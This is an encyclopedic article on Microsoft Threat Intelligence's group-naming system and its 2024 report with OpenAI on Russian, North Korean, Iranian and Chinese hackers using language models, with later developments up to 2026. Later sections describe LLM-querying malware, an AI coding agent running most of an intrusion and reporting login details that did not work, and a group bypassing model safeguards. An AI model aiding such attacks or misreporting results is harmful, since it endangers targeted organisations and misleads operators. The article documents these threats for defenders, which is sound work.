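# Microsoft Threat Intelligence and its 2024 report on state hackers' use of language models

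## The Microsoft unit and how it tracks state hackers

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that five hacking groups with ties to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China had been using large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write prose or code. The groups used them for research, scripting, translation and phishing messages. Microsoft wrote that neither company had yet seen a particularly novel attack technique result from this. People still cite the report because it names the groups, draws on both companies' direct evidence, and provides a baseline from a known date, so its conclusion can be compared with what hackers did later.

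Microsoft Threat Intelligence, the company's unit for tracking state and criminal hackers, did Microsoft's share of the work. The unit still publishes on the subject, and *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* appeared at the end of October 2026. What the unit could know about hackers' use of AI in 2024 depended on how it identifies hacking groups.

### From MSTIC to Microsoft Threat Intelligence

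John Lambert, a security engineer who had joined Microsoft in 2000, announced the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC, pronounced "mystic") in an email in November 2014. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Microsoft’s 50th Anniversary* (2025), Lambert gave two reasons for creating it. First, customers were moving their data into Microsoft's cloud and the hackers who targeted them were following, which gave Microsoft a duty to protect those customers and a new view of attacks. Second, Windows, Office and the cloud platform Azure each had a security team, but no team studied the attackers themselves. Lambert argued that it was too late to start learning about a hacking group once it had turned up in one of those products.

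Lambert had earlier hunted attackers through the crash reports that Windows and Office send to Microsoft, work he described in a September 2022 interview for Globes' *How threat intelligence became key to Microsoft's computer security*. Attackers cannot test an exploit for an unknown flaw on every version of the software, so it sometimes fails, which can crash the program. The crash report then contains traces of the attempted attack. In 2008 this work led Lambert to a Windows flaw so serious that Microsoft broke its update schedule to fix it.

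Lambert, who founded MSTIC, led it until June 2022, when he moved to a broader post as head of threat intelligence and security research. He no longer led MSTIC when the February 2024 report came out. For years the team had published little. Jeremy Dallman, then a program manager there, said in Security Unlocked's *Tracking Nation State Actors* (2021) that the team had never done anything like the public summary of state hacking it contributed to Microsoft's 2020 Digital Defense Report.

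By April 2023 Microsoft was using the wider name Microsoft Threat Intelligence for a community of analysts, data scientists and penetration testers (people who attack systems with permission to find weak points) who work with specialists in geopolitics and disinformation. MSTIC continued inside it, and Lambert still spoke in 2025 of hiring people into the team. After a later reshuffle, the company's cyber intelligence teams continued to report directly to Igor Tsyganskiy, its global chief information security officer, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense*. Sherrod DeGrippo, who hosted the unit's podcast and rose to general manager for global threat intelligence, left for the security company Palo Alto Networks in mid-2026 (Joseph, 2026, in Cyber Magazine).

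Another Microsoft team, the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), reports on influence operations, which are efforts, usually by a state, to shape opinion while hiding who is behind them. Its analysts also track state threats more generally, as Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today’s nation-state threats* shows. Clint Watts was MTAC's general manager when the February 2024 report came out.

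The Digital Crimes Unit handles legal action. Dallman explained that it gathers evidence about a hacking group and obtains court orders to seize the internet domains the group uses. The effect is often temporary because hackers typically rebuild and return.

### From scattered evidence to a named group

Security analysts use the term threat actor for a hacking group that they track as one entity because its methods, infrastructure and targets match over time. They call the methods TTPs, short for tactics, techniques and procedures. Attribution is the judgement that an activity belongs to a particular group, or that a group works for a particular state. These judgements need different evidence, and analysts usually link activity to a group well before they link the group to a state.

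MSTIC tracks hackers through logs. Lambert likes to quote a French criminologist's maxim that "every contact leaves a trace", and an intruder who signs in to a mailbox or installs malware leaves entries in somebody's records. Much of MSTIC's early work was finding out which of Microsoft's datasets held such entries and learning to search them at the scale of a cloud company. The team also exchanged findings with other technology and security companies, victims and governments.

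In a password spray, an attacker tries guesses against many accounts at once. Dallman described a 2020 campaign in which one Russian group aimed thousands of guesses at hundreds of organisations within short periods, through thousands of internet addresses and anonymising services. An analyst can learn almost nothing from one failed sign-in in such a campaign, but may recognise the combined pattern of timing, addresses and targets next time.

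When Microsoft's analysts first detect new activity, they may know only some of the victims, the malware on their machines and the servers from which the attackers control it. They give this cluster of activity a temporary label, the word "Storm" and a four-digit number, so that every team in the company can file evidence under the same heading. They then add evidence from Microsoft's own data and from other companies' reports. If the cluster matches a group that Microsoft already tracks, analysts fold it into that group and widen the group's definition. Several clusters can also merge into a new group. Before giving a group a full name, Microsoft wants to know its infrastructure, tools, victims and motive, and to have high confidence about the origin or identity of the people responsible.

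A Storm number can take years to become a name, and some never do. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), two Microsoft analysts discussed the North Korean group Coral Sleet but still mostly called it Storm-1877, the label under which one of them had followed it for about three years. Microsoft's current naming guide lists two earlier Storm numbers for another North Korean group, Citrine Sleet.

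Microsoft may already know something about a group that has only a number. The guide lists some Storm groups under China or Russia and others as financially motivated. Storm-3358, for example, began attacking financial firms in October 2026 with ARTEX, an agentic framework (software that lets a language model plan steps, run tools and react to results with little human prompting). Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) already described the group as financially motivated.

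Attributing hacking to a state is the harder step. Dallman defined state activity as hacking that originates in a particular country with the intent to further its national interests. Analysts have to infer that intent, largely from who the victims are and what the intruders take. Microsoft's wording in February 2024 varied by group. It tied the Russian group to a numbered unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and assessed that the Iranian one was connected to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It described the two Chinese groups only as "state-affiliated". Microsoft published these judgements without the evidence behind them, so readers can check them mainly against the work of other security companies that track overlapping groups.

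AI may make the first kind of attribution harder as well. A Microsoft analyst who appears in the March 2026 podcast as Vlad H. recalled a colleague who could name the author of a piece of malware from how its imports (the outside functions it calls on) were arranged. Vlad H. said that code from a language model has no such personal style, and that changing the prompt changes how the code is written. This is a practitioner's expectation that has not yet been tested by measurement. A group's choice of targets should be much harder to randomise than its code, because the group runs the operation to reach those targets.

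### The weather names

Until 2023 Microsoft named the groups it tracked after chemical elements, and a librarian in the team's UK office assigned the names. Dallman said that code names were useful partly because analysts cannot always tie a group to a country. The element names did not indicate a group's origin. In April 2023 Microsoft switched to weather-themed names, in which the second word stands for a country or a motive: Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran, Typhoon for China, Tempest for groups seeking money, and Flood for influence operations. The first word distinguishes groups within a family. Giving a state group a full name now means publicly attributing it to a country, which helps explain why Microsoft keeps so many clusters under Storm numbers.

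The first version of the scheme covered eight countries. The current guide covers 23, including the United States (Tornado) and the United Kingdom (Fog), though Microsoft's public list contains no group from either family.

Forest Blizzard, for example, is Microsoft's name for the Russian group behind the 2020 password spray. Microsoft used to call it Strontium, and other companies call it Fancy Bear or APT28 (APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a common label for well-resourced hackers). According to Microsoft's profile *Forest Blizzard*, the group breaks in by guessing passwords, exploiting flaws in web applications and spear-phishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for one chosen person or organisation. Forest Blizzard and the other four groups in the February 2024 report appear below.

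| Microsoft's name | Earlier name | Country | Overlapping names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Strontium | Russia | APT28, Fancy Bear |
| Emerald Sleet | Thallium | North Korea | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Curium | Iran | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten, Yellow Liderc |
| Charcoal Typhoon | Chromium | China | Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel, Bronze University |
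| Salmon Typhoon | Sodium | China | APT4, Maverick Panda |

Microsoft deliberately uses the cautious word "overlapping" for these names. Each company defines a group from the evidence it has, so two companies' names seldom cover exactly the same activity. Microsoft's guide, for example, lists the name Imperial Kitten beside three separate Iranian groups.

In 2025 Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike published a joint table matching their names for hacking groups, and Google and Palo Alto Networks agreed to contribute. Satter and Vicens reported for Reuters in *'Forest Blizzard' vs 'Fancy Bear'* that the companies also hoped to bring in the US government. The table only translates between the naming systems, and the partners did not intend to create a single standard, according to Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming*.

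### The scale of the tracking

In February 2024 Microsoft said that it tracked more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state actors and 50 ransomware groups. It had given the same figures in April 2023, so they were at least ten months old. In its 2024 Digital Defense Report, an annual survey of threats, Microsoft counted more than 1,500 groups, over 600 of them state actors. A fivefold rise in so short a time seems more likely to come from a change in what the company counts as a group than from new hackers alone.

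Microsoft also often cites the number of security signals it processes, meaning data points from cloud services, computers, software and partners. Microsoft (2026) put it at more than 165 trillion a day in the 2026 Digital Defense Report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. Cox (2026) introduced that edition on 1 October in *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*. The daily count was 65 trillion in 2023 and 78 trillion in 2024, and it had passed 100 trillion by October 2025, when Microsoft published *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025).

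The growth in signals may reflect how much data Microsoft collects more than how many hackers there are, because a signal is not an attack. A large volume of signals is also not enough to expose state groups. Lambert pointed out that their operations are so small that they never show up on a dashboard unless somebody is already studying the people behind them.

### The division of labour with OpenAI

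In January 2021 a host of Microsoft's security podcast asked Dallman whether state hackers were using AI. Dallman had indications but no conclusive evidence, "short of us walking into their infrastructure and taking pictures". Microsoft could see attacks arrive but not how the attackers prepared them. When hackers began to do some of that preparation using a commercial chatbot, the company running it had a record of what they did there.

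In the joint investigation, Microsoft's analysts started with infrastructure they had already tied to groups they tracked, collected activity coming from it, and shared what they had with OpenAI. OpenAI looked for malicious use on its own platform, studied what the account holders had been doing, and closed the accounts. Its investigators use OpenAI's own models to pursue leads and assess what users are trying to do, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Neither company explained what evidence tied a particular account to a particular group, or how many accounts OpenAI closed.

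On the same day, Microsoft made the practice a policy. It committed to cutting off any tracked group that it finds using its own AI services. If it detects a group on another provider's service, it will promptly notify that provider and share the relevant data, so that the provider can verify the finding independently and act under its own rules. Microsoft also promised to exchange information regularly with others in the field and to tell the public, "as appropriate", what it had found and done.

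### Provider visibility

Starting from known infrastructure can expose use that looks innocent. A question about radar imaging could come from a student, and OpenAI would have little reason to examine it until Microsoft reported that the person asking worked from Forest Blizzard's machines. On the March 2026 podcast, Greg Schlomer, a Microsoft analyst of North Korean groups, made a related point about North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. They use language models to write CVs and cover letters, just as genuine applicants do. Because they have no need to trick the model, a filter that checks only the text of requests will miss them.

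Because of this starting point, the method will not find groups that Microsoft does not track, and it will probably miss a tracked group that opens its account from a new address with no link to its earlier operations. Microsoft called the five groups a sample, which it chose to illustrate the tactics, techniques and procedures that the industry most needed to follow.

A second limit is that every AI company reporting on misuse can see only the accounts and models on its own service. OpenAI can read a draft phishing message in a chat log but cannot tell whether anyone sent it. Microsoft might see the message arrive if the target is a customer, but would then have to connect it to the chat log. Neither company can see a hacker's conversations with a rival's chatbot, or with a model the hacker runs on a private machine, as some now do. Microsoft said the research had found no significant attacks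 "employing the LLMs we monitor closely", which is a narrower claim than many summaries suggested. OpenAI conceded that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse even on its own platform.

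## What the February 2024 report found

Microsoft published its findings in a blog post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, and OpenAI published a shorter companion post. The same month, Microsoft summarized its findings for executives in the sixth issue of its Cyber Signals briefing, *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024).

These documents cover activity in 2023 and, at most, the first weeks of 2024. Microsoft gave a date for only one group's use of language models, saying that Salmon Typhoon used them "throughout 2023". GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest public model for most of that year, but neither company said which models the groups had used.

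For each group, Microsoft gave a profile, a short account of what the group had asked the models, and a list of labels classifying the requests. It paraphrased the requests and did not say how many there were. It also did not trace any of the models' answers to an attack on a particular victim.

### What each group asked for

Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence group, targets defence, transport, energy, government and IT organisations as well as NGOs. Microsoft assessed that its hacking plays a significant supporting role in Russia's war in Ukraine. The group asked about satellite communication protocols, radar imaging and related technical parameters, which OpenAI described as the group's main use of the service. Microsoft thought this research might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine, which would mean the hackers were doing it for other parts of the armed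 forces. Forest Blizzard also wanted help with basic scripts for handling files, selecting data, matching patterns in text and running several processes at once. Microsoft thought all this looked like a group exploring what a new technology could do.

Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, gathers intelligence from experts on the country. In 2023 it emailed experts while posing as universities and NGOs, hoping they would reply with their views on policy towards North Korea. An operation like this may need only a convincing email, because the reply contains the information the group wants. Emerald Sleet used language models to find think tanks, government organisations and experts concerned with defence or with North Korea's nuclear programme, and to draft text that Microsoft thought was probably for spear-phishing. OpenAI described the search more broadly, as one for defence specialists across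 the Asia-Pacific region.

Emerald Sleet also asked the models to explain publicly known software flaws, such as "Follina", a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool. Microsoft reported no attempt to find new flaws. The group's other requests were for basic scripts and help with web technologies.

Crimson Sandstorm, the Iranian group, has targeted defence, shipping, transport, healthcare and technology organisations since at least 2017. It often relies on deceptive messages and watering hole attacks, in which hackers compromise a website their targets are likely to visit. The group had the models write phishing emails, including one made to look like it came from an international development agency and another meant to draw prominent feminists to a website it had built.

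Crimson Sandstorm's coding requests covered app and web development, collecting data from websites, communicating with remote servers, running tasks when a user signs in, and sending information from a computer by email. The last request fits what analysts already knew about the group, since earlier research had found that some of its malware received commands by email. Microsoft said the group's overall use of AI also fit its known behavior.

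Crimson Sandstorm also asked for help avoiding detection on a compromised machine, including code to evade security software, ways to turn off antivirus protection, and a way to delete files once a program had closed. Microsoft wrote that the group was "attempting" this and did not say how much help the group received. OpenAI described the activity more mildly, saying the group had researched common ways that malware could evade detection.

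The targets of Charcoal Typhoon, one of the two Chinese groups, include governments, universities, communications infrastructure, oil and gas companies and IT firms, mostly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. The group also takes an interest in people around the world who oppose China's policies. Microsoft saw "limited exploration" of how language models could support the group's technical work. Charcoal Typhoon used them to develop tools, write and refine scripts, and understand widely available security software. It also used them to translate and write messages, probably to establish contact with targets or manipulate them. OpenAI added that the group had used them to research companies and debug code.

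Some of Charcoal Typhoon's requests were for help with advanced commands and gaining deeper access to a system. Microsoft called these representative of what intruders do after breaking in, so they were closer to a live intrusion than most of the other groups' requests. Microsoft did not say that Charcoal Typhoon had used the answers inside a victim's network.

Salmon Typhoon, the other Chinese group, has operated on and off for more than a decade. It has targeted US defence contractors, government agencies and organisations working on cryptographic technology. The group asked the models about intelligence agencies, notable individuals, regional politics, US influence, cybersecurity and other hacking groups. Microsoft compared this to using a search engine, and suggested that Salmon Typhoon was testing how well the models worked as a source on potentially sensitive topics. The group also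 used them to translate computing terms and technical papers. Microsoft reported that it showed interest in specific file types and in ways of concealing things within an operating system, which OpenAI described as common ways to hide running processes.

Salmon Typhoon asked a model for help finding and fixing errors in code. It also requested potentially malicious code, which the model refused to provide. This is the only refusal that either company described. It is weak evidence of how well the safeguards worked, because most of the other requests gave a model little reason to refuse.

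### The labels and what MITRE did with them

Microsoft wanted security teams to record this kind of activity in a common vocabulary. It turned to MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's purpose at some stage of an operation, such as reconnaissance, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a similar catalogue for AI systems. In November 2023, MITRE (2023) had already announced that it and Microsoft had added material to ATLAS on the weaknesses of systems that use generative AI.

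In February 2024 Microsoft proposed a set of "LLM-themed TTPs" for the two catalogues. It assigned these labels to the five groups as follows.

| Label | Forest Blizzard | Emerald Sleet | Crimson Sandstorm | Charcoal Typhoon | Salmon Typhoon | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
| LLM-supported social engineering | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
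| LLM-refined operational command techniques | | | | ✓ | ✓ | 2 |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | | ✓ | | | | 1 |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | | | ✓ | | | 1 |
| LLM-aided technical translation and explanation | | | | | ✓ | 1 |

The tally counts groups, so a group that asked for one script counts as much as one that asked for hundreds. The labels are also loosely defined. Microsoft described reconnaissance in its general discussion as learning about potential victims, but defined it in the appendix as gathering intelligence on technologies and potential vulnerabilities. Emerald Sleet's search for experts fits only the first definition. Forest Blizzard's reading on radar imaging fits the second better, though Microsoft's account doesn't connect it to a hacking target.

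The appendix, which Microsoft presented as the full list, contains nine labels. Four of them match none of the five groups:

- LLM-aided development, meaning help with building tools and programs, including malware
- LLM-optimized payload crafting, meaning help with the code that an attack delivers
- LLM-directed security feature bypass, meaning ways around protections such as two-factor authentication
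- LLM-advised resource development, meaning help with making or modifying tools and with planning operations

Microsoft said that the appendix drew on both its investigations and "other potential misuse of AI," so these four labels are not evidence that it had caught anyone doing these things. The appendix also omits, without explanation, two labels that Microsoft did assign, operational command and technical translation. The boundaries between labels are also unclear. Charcoal Typhoon's tool development could have been labeled LLM-aided development, and Crimson Sandstorm's questions about disabling antivirus could have been labeled security feature bypass.

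MITRE at first adopted much less than Microsoft had proposed. It created a single entry, Artificial Intelligence, on 11 March 2024, according to the copy in Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The entry is a sub-technique under Resource Development, the tactic for what attackers acquire or build before an operation. MITRE included it in version 15 of ATT&CK on 23 April, about ten weeks after Microsoft's post, and MITRE's *Updates* (2024) lists a Microsoft Threat Intelligence analyst among that release's contributors. The entry described obtaining a language model as a way of "outsourcing or automating certain tasks", gave reconnaissance, scripting, phishing, vulnerability research and payloads as examples, and cited both companies' posts.

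Two years later, MITRE gave some of these uses their own entries in version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists the new techniques. One of them, Query Public AI Services, is close to Microsoft's reconnaissance label. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) page lists the February 2024 post first among its sources and gives two examples. In one, Kimsuky, the group that overlaps with Emerald Sleet, used language models to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts.

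Another new technique, Generate Content, covers much of what Microsoft called LLM-supported social engineering, including phishing text and translation. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) defines the written form of this technique by what the attacker produces, so it includes phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. MITRE lists malicious code elsewhere in its catalogue.

MITRE's ATLAS has comparable entries. *Generative AI* covers attackers who obtain language models, including open models they run themselves. *Generate Malicious Commands* is closest to Microsoft's operational command label, and cites a later campaign by APT28, the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard.

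MITRE kept the subject matter of several of Microsoft's labels but not their names. There is a good argument for this approach. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 actions it recorded fitted existing ATT&CK categories, so a separate AI label for each activity would have added little to a description of what the attackers were doing.

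Guru and colleagues could not classify a model running an operation by itself, moving from one stage to the next and deciding what to do on the way. None of Microsoft's labels describes that either. In June 2026, they were discussing possible changes with MITRE. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October, added more AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October.

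### "Another productivity tool"

Microsoft concluded that the groups' behaviour was consistent with attackers using AI as "another productivity tool". It reported no particularly novel techniques and no significant attacks using the models the companies monitored closely.

These findings could all be true even if AI is quite useful to hackers, because it can make a familiar technique faster or cheaper without making it novel. Phishing, for example, is a familiar technique even when the email is in fluent English. Microsoft did not measure how much time the groups saved or whether their messages deceived more people, so "productivity tool" describes the kind of help they got but not how much. Microsoft also did not define "significant". It described the activity as "early-stage, incremental moves" and expected attackers to keep probing what the technology could do.

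Microsoft did measure the benefit for defenders, in a randomised trial of Copilot for Security, its AI assistant for security analysts. Cyber Signals reported that among 149 people with basic IT skills who were new to security, those who used the assistant were 44 percent more accurate across all tasks and 26 percent faster. Microsoft ran the trial itself, on a product that customers were already testing, and novice analysts are a poor stand-in for experienced state hackers. Still, a hacking group that made similar gains on its routine work could do noticeably more without changing its techniques.

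Cyber Signals made stronger claims than the blog post in places. It described "an influx of perfectly written emails" now that attackers had AI, but gave no figure. Homa Hayatyfar, a data science manager at Microsoft, said that AI could bring more sophistication to attacks and that the company had seen this with the more than 300 groups it tracked. The five case studies do not support so broad a claim. The briefing also warned that three seconds of recorded speech were enough to train a model to imitate someone's voice, but none of the five groups' requests involved voice imitation.

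OpenAI supported the modest assessment with earlier red-teaming of GPT-4, in which testers, including outside cybersecurity experts, tried to misuse the model to find out what it could do. The tests found that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks beyond what was already possible with public non-AI tools. OpenAI wrote that the five groups' activity was consistent with this finding.

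In the summary at the top of the same post, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that its findings "show" its models to have only such limited capabilities. The account records cannot establish this, because they contain only what five groups chose to ask, and a group that wants a translation or a simple script does not test the most a model can do. The red-teaming is better evidence, but it applies to GPT-4, not to later models.

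Microsoft concluded that the usual protections still mattered, because attackers would probably use AI to improve attacks that already depended on deceiving people or finding unsecured devices. It recommended multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to sign in, and Zero Trust, an approach in which systems check every request for access, even those from inside the network.

### Microsoft's four principles

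Microsoft announced four principles with the findings, committing to act against hackers on its own AI services, notify other providers, collaborate, and be transparent. The principles apply to state hacking groups, cybercrime syndicates and "advanced persistent manipulators", a term for groups that run sustained influence operations.

Microsoft's promise of transparency applies to use "detected within our systems". That wording does not clearly cover cases like the one it had just published, in which the accounts were on OpenAI's service.

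Microsoft said the principles were in line with the White House's executive order on AI and would advance the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety from November 2023. OpenAI described a similar approach, with monitoring, information sharing and public reporting "when warranted". It also committed to using what it learned from misuse to improve its safeguards, but did not specifically promise to alert other providers. Neither company set a deadline for notifying anyone or a threshold for making a case public.

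## How the findings were received and how they have held up

The report made the news on the day it came out, and some of the coverage was more alarming than Microsoft's account. ITPro's headline was "Microsoft and OpenAI warn state-backed threat actors are using generative AI en masse ...", whereas Microsoft had described "early-stage, incremental moves" by five groups. ITPro's article was more careful than its headline, describing the groups as attempting to use AI and saying that Salmon Typhoon's use appeared to be limited to research. But it also said that Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites and radar gave the group valuable insights on potential targets, while Microsoft had tied the questions to possible military operations in Ukraine.

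TechTarget's *Microsoft, OpenAI warn nation-state hackers are abusing LLMs* was closer to the original, reporting that AI had not yet made attacks more dangerous but that Microsoft expected this to change. TechTarget added that earlier research on AI-written phishing had produced mixed results, with some security vendors finding the emails no more effective.

*Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use generative AI* (Bajak, 2024), an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, covered the report. None of the security experts in the story disputed the findings. Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, said that "of course" bad actors were using language models. Edward Amoroso, a New York University professor and former chief security officer of AT&T, accepted that the threat might not be obvious yet, but predicted that the models would eventually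 become one of the most powerful weapons in every state's military. Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, criticised Microsoft for selling defences against a problem it was helping to create.

On AI safety forums, people took the news as concrete evidence of misuse they had warned about, such as help with spear-phishing. Some more sceptical commenters pointed out that every group came from a country at odds with the United States. One of them was surprised that state hackers would use a commercial chatbot when they could do such work themselves.

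### Is AI only a productivity tool?

Google agreed with Microsoft in its first major report on the subject, a January 2025 study of how hackers had used its Gemini chatbot during 2024. TechTarget reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had misused Gemini but failed to find novel techniques or vulnerabilities with it. They included more than ten Iranian groups, 20 Chinese and nine North Korean, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers*. Google's analysts concluded that AI could be useful to hackers but was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be".

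This was stronger evidence than Microsoft's five examples, because it covered dozens of groups and another company's model. The description of AI as a productivity tool therefore seems sound for 2023 and 2024, at least for the use these companies could see.

Google revised its view ten months later, in November 2025. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote that hackers were no longer using AI only for productivity and were experimenting with new AI-enabled malware in live operations. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described five malicious programs with novel AI features. Google had seen three of them in real operations and classed the other two as experimental.

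One of the three belonged to a group from the 2024 report. In June 2025 Google found APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, using a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL requested commands from an open language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, through the online platform Hugging Face and ran whatever came back, whereas malware normally contains the commands it will run. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

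PROMPTSTEAL used those commands to gather documents and information about the victim's computer. Spies have long done this by other means, but putting a model inside the malware was new, and it went well beyond the basic scripting help that Forest Blizzard had sought in 2023. Google's other examples were less impressive. PROMPTFLUX, a program designed to have Gemini rewrite its code to avoid detection, was unfinished and could not compromise a victim's network. In the same report, Google described a Chinese-linked hacker whose use of Gemini still brought the kind of productivity gains found in its January study.

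Also in November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its AI coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases, and some of the login details Claude reported obtaining did not work. The group relied mainly on existing hacking tools, but it handed most of the work to a model, which none of the five groups in Microsoft's 2024 report had done.

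In March 2026, Microsoft wrote that most malicious use of AI still consisted of producing text, code or media, while people chose the targets and decided when to deploy malware. It had not yet seen "large-scale use of agentic AI", mainly because the technology was unreliable and risky for the hackers themselves. As its example of hackers researching known software flaws, Microsoft still used Emerald Sleet's interest in Follina from the 2024 investigation.

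A notable exception in the March report was Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that had used agentic tools in a workflow running from building fake company websites to testing and deploying malware. It had also bypassed a model's safeguards to produce malicious code. Microsoft wrote of "early signals of a transition" to agentic AI, but CyberScoop's *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes* described the transition as already underway.

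In October 2026 Microsoft ranked the most active North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) gives the placings:

| Stage, from highest to lowest | Groups |
|---|---|
| Operationalized (AI throughout the group's work) | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet |
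| Expanding | Emerald Sleet |
| Emerging (experimental) | None |

Emerald Sleet, the only North Korean group in the 2024 report, now ranked below all the others. Microsoft had seen it use voice and video that might have been AI-generated. Overall, Microsoft judged North Korean adoption of AI to be high, but said people still directed the operations.

The October report also gave rare evidence of how quickly hackers were producing phishing material. It described more than 100 phishing documents that Onyx Sleet had made in August and September 2026, with details tailored to the targets. Their metadata showed that the group had produced dozens at a time within minutes, and Microsoft thought it highly likely that the group had used an AI platform. The timing alone does not prove this, since an ordinary script can fill in templates just as quickly. It also doesn't show whether the documents fooled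 more people.

### ARTEX

The change since March was clearest in Microsoft's report of 25 November 2026, which described ARTEX, an open-source agentic framework for penetration testing that first appeared in July 2026. According to Microsoft, ARTEX can go from a first look at an organisation to lasting, privileged access within minutes.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX, the agentic AI framework* (2026) named six groups that had abused the framework: Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon from China, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet from North Korea, and two clusters with temporary labels, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. None of them was among the five groups in the 2024 report (Salt Typhoon is a different group from Salmon Typhoon). US agencies believe that Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, so skilled hackers used ARTEX too.

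Hours before Microsoft published, news organisations reported that attackers had allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA and two other US intelligence bodies (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*). The FBI had issued its own warning about two weeks earlier. Reports also linked the tool to attacks on financial institutions in South Korea and Japan.

Microsoft nevertheless said that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques". It combines existing penetration-testing tools and methods, and the groups used it to speed up the network mapping, password attacks and web application exploitation they were already doing. By default it does not conceal its activity, and defenders can recognise it from a burst of varied requests at machine speed.

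By Microsoft's own test, the 2024 conclusion still held, because ARTEX had brought no novel technique. But the phrase "productivity tool" no longer fit as well. In 2023 Charcoal Typhoon could ask a model about advanced commands, but one of its hackers still had to read the answer and decide what to do with it. With ARTEX, software does much of that work and retries when a step fails. A security team that might once have had days to notice an intruder may now have minutes. Microsoft similarly wrote in its 2026 Digital Defense Report that AI had shortened the security cycle "from days to minutes".

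The evidence on ARTEX does not show how much more successful it makes state hackers. Microsoft described how fast the tool can work, but that does not establish how often the named groups broke into systems with it. Still, Microsoft's March position that nobody was using agentic AI on a large scale had lasted less than eight months. Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet began using ARTEX in October, and Microsoft published its North Korean report at the end of that month.

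In November 2026, Google reported that a suspected North Korean group called MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE had exploited AI coding assistants to distribute malware in several intrusions at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). The 2024 report had covered only hackers' use of models as assistants. AI tools that help to spread an attack are a different problem, which closing the hackers' own chatbot accounts will not solve.

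### Does the report show only what providers can see?

One objection to the 2024 findings is that they came from accounts on OpenAI's service. A state group would have good reason to keep important secrets off a US company's chatbot, so the accounts OpenAI closed might have held only the least sensitive work. If so, the modest requests would reflect the hackers' caution as much as AI's usefulness to them.

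An attack can leave traces in Microsoft's own data whichever model the attacker used. If AI had given state hackers a dramatic new method in 2023, some sign of it should have appeared there or in other security companies' records. Preparation is harder to detect this way, because a victim's records can show a new kind of intrusion but not that a hacker used a private model to choose the victim or translate a stolen document.

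In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians provided some direct evidence of this hidden activity. Its analysts had spent months tracking servers that Kimsuky, which overlaps with the group Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, was using to control its malware. The hackers had also used these servers for development and research, and the logs recorded some of that work. This came close to the conclusive evidence that Microsoft's Jeremy Dallman had lacked in 2021.

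Genians found traces of three programs for running language models on a private machine: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Kimsuky had also set up retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches a chosen collection of documents before answering. Genians suggested that the group could use this to find valuable information in large amounts of stolen material. The group had also collected components for building AI agents and speech-recognition software, which could help it find such information in recorded calls.

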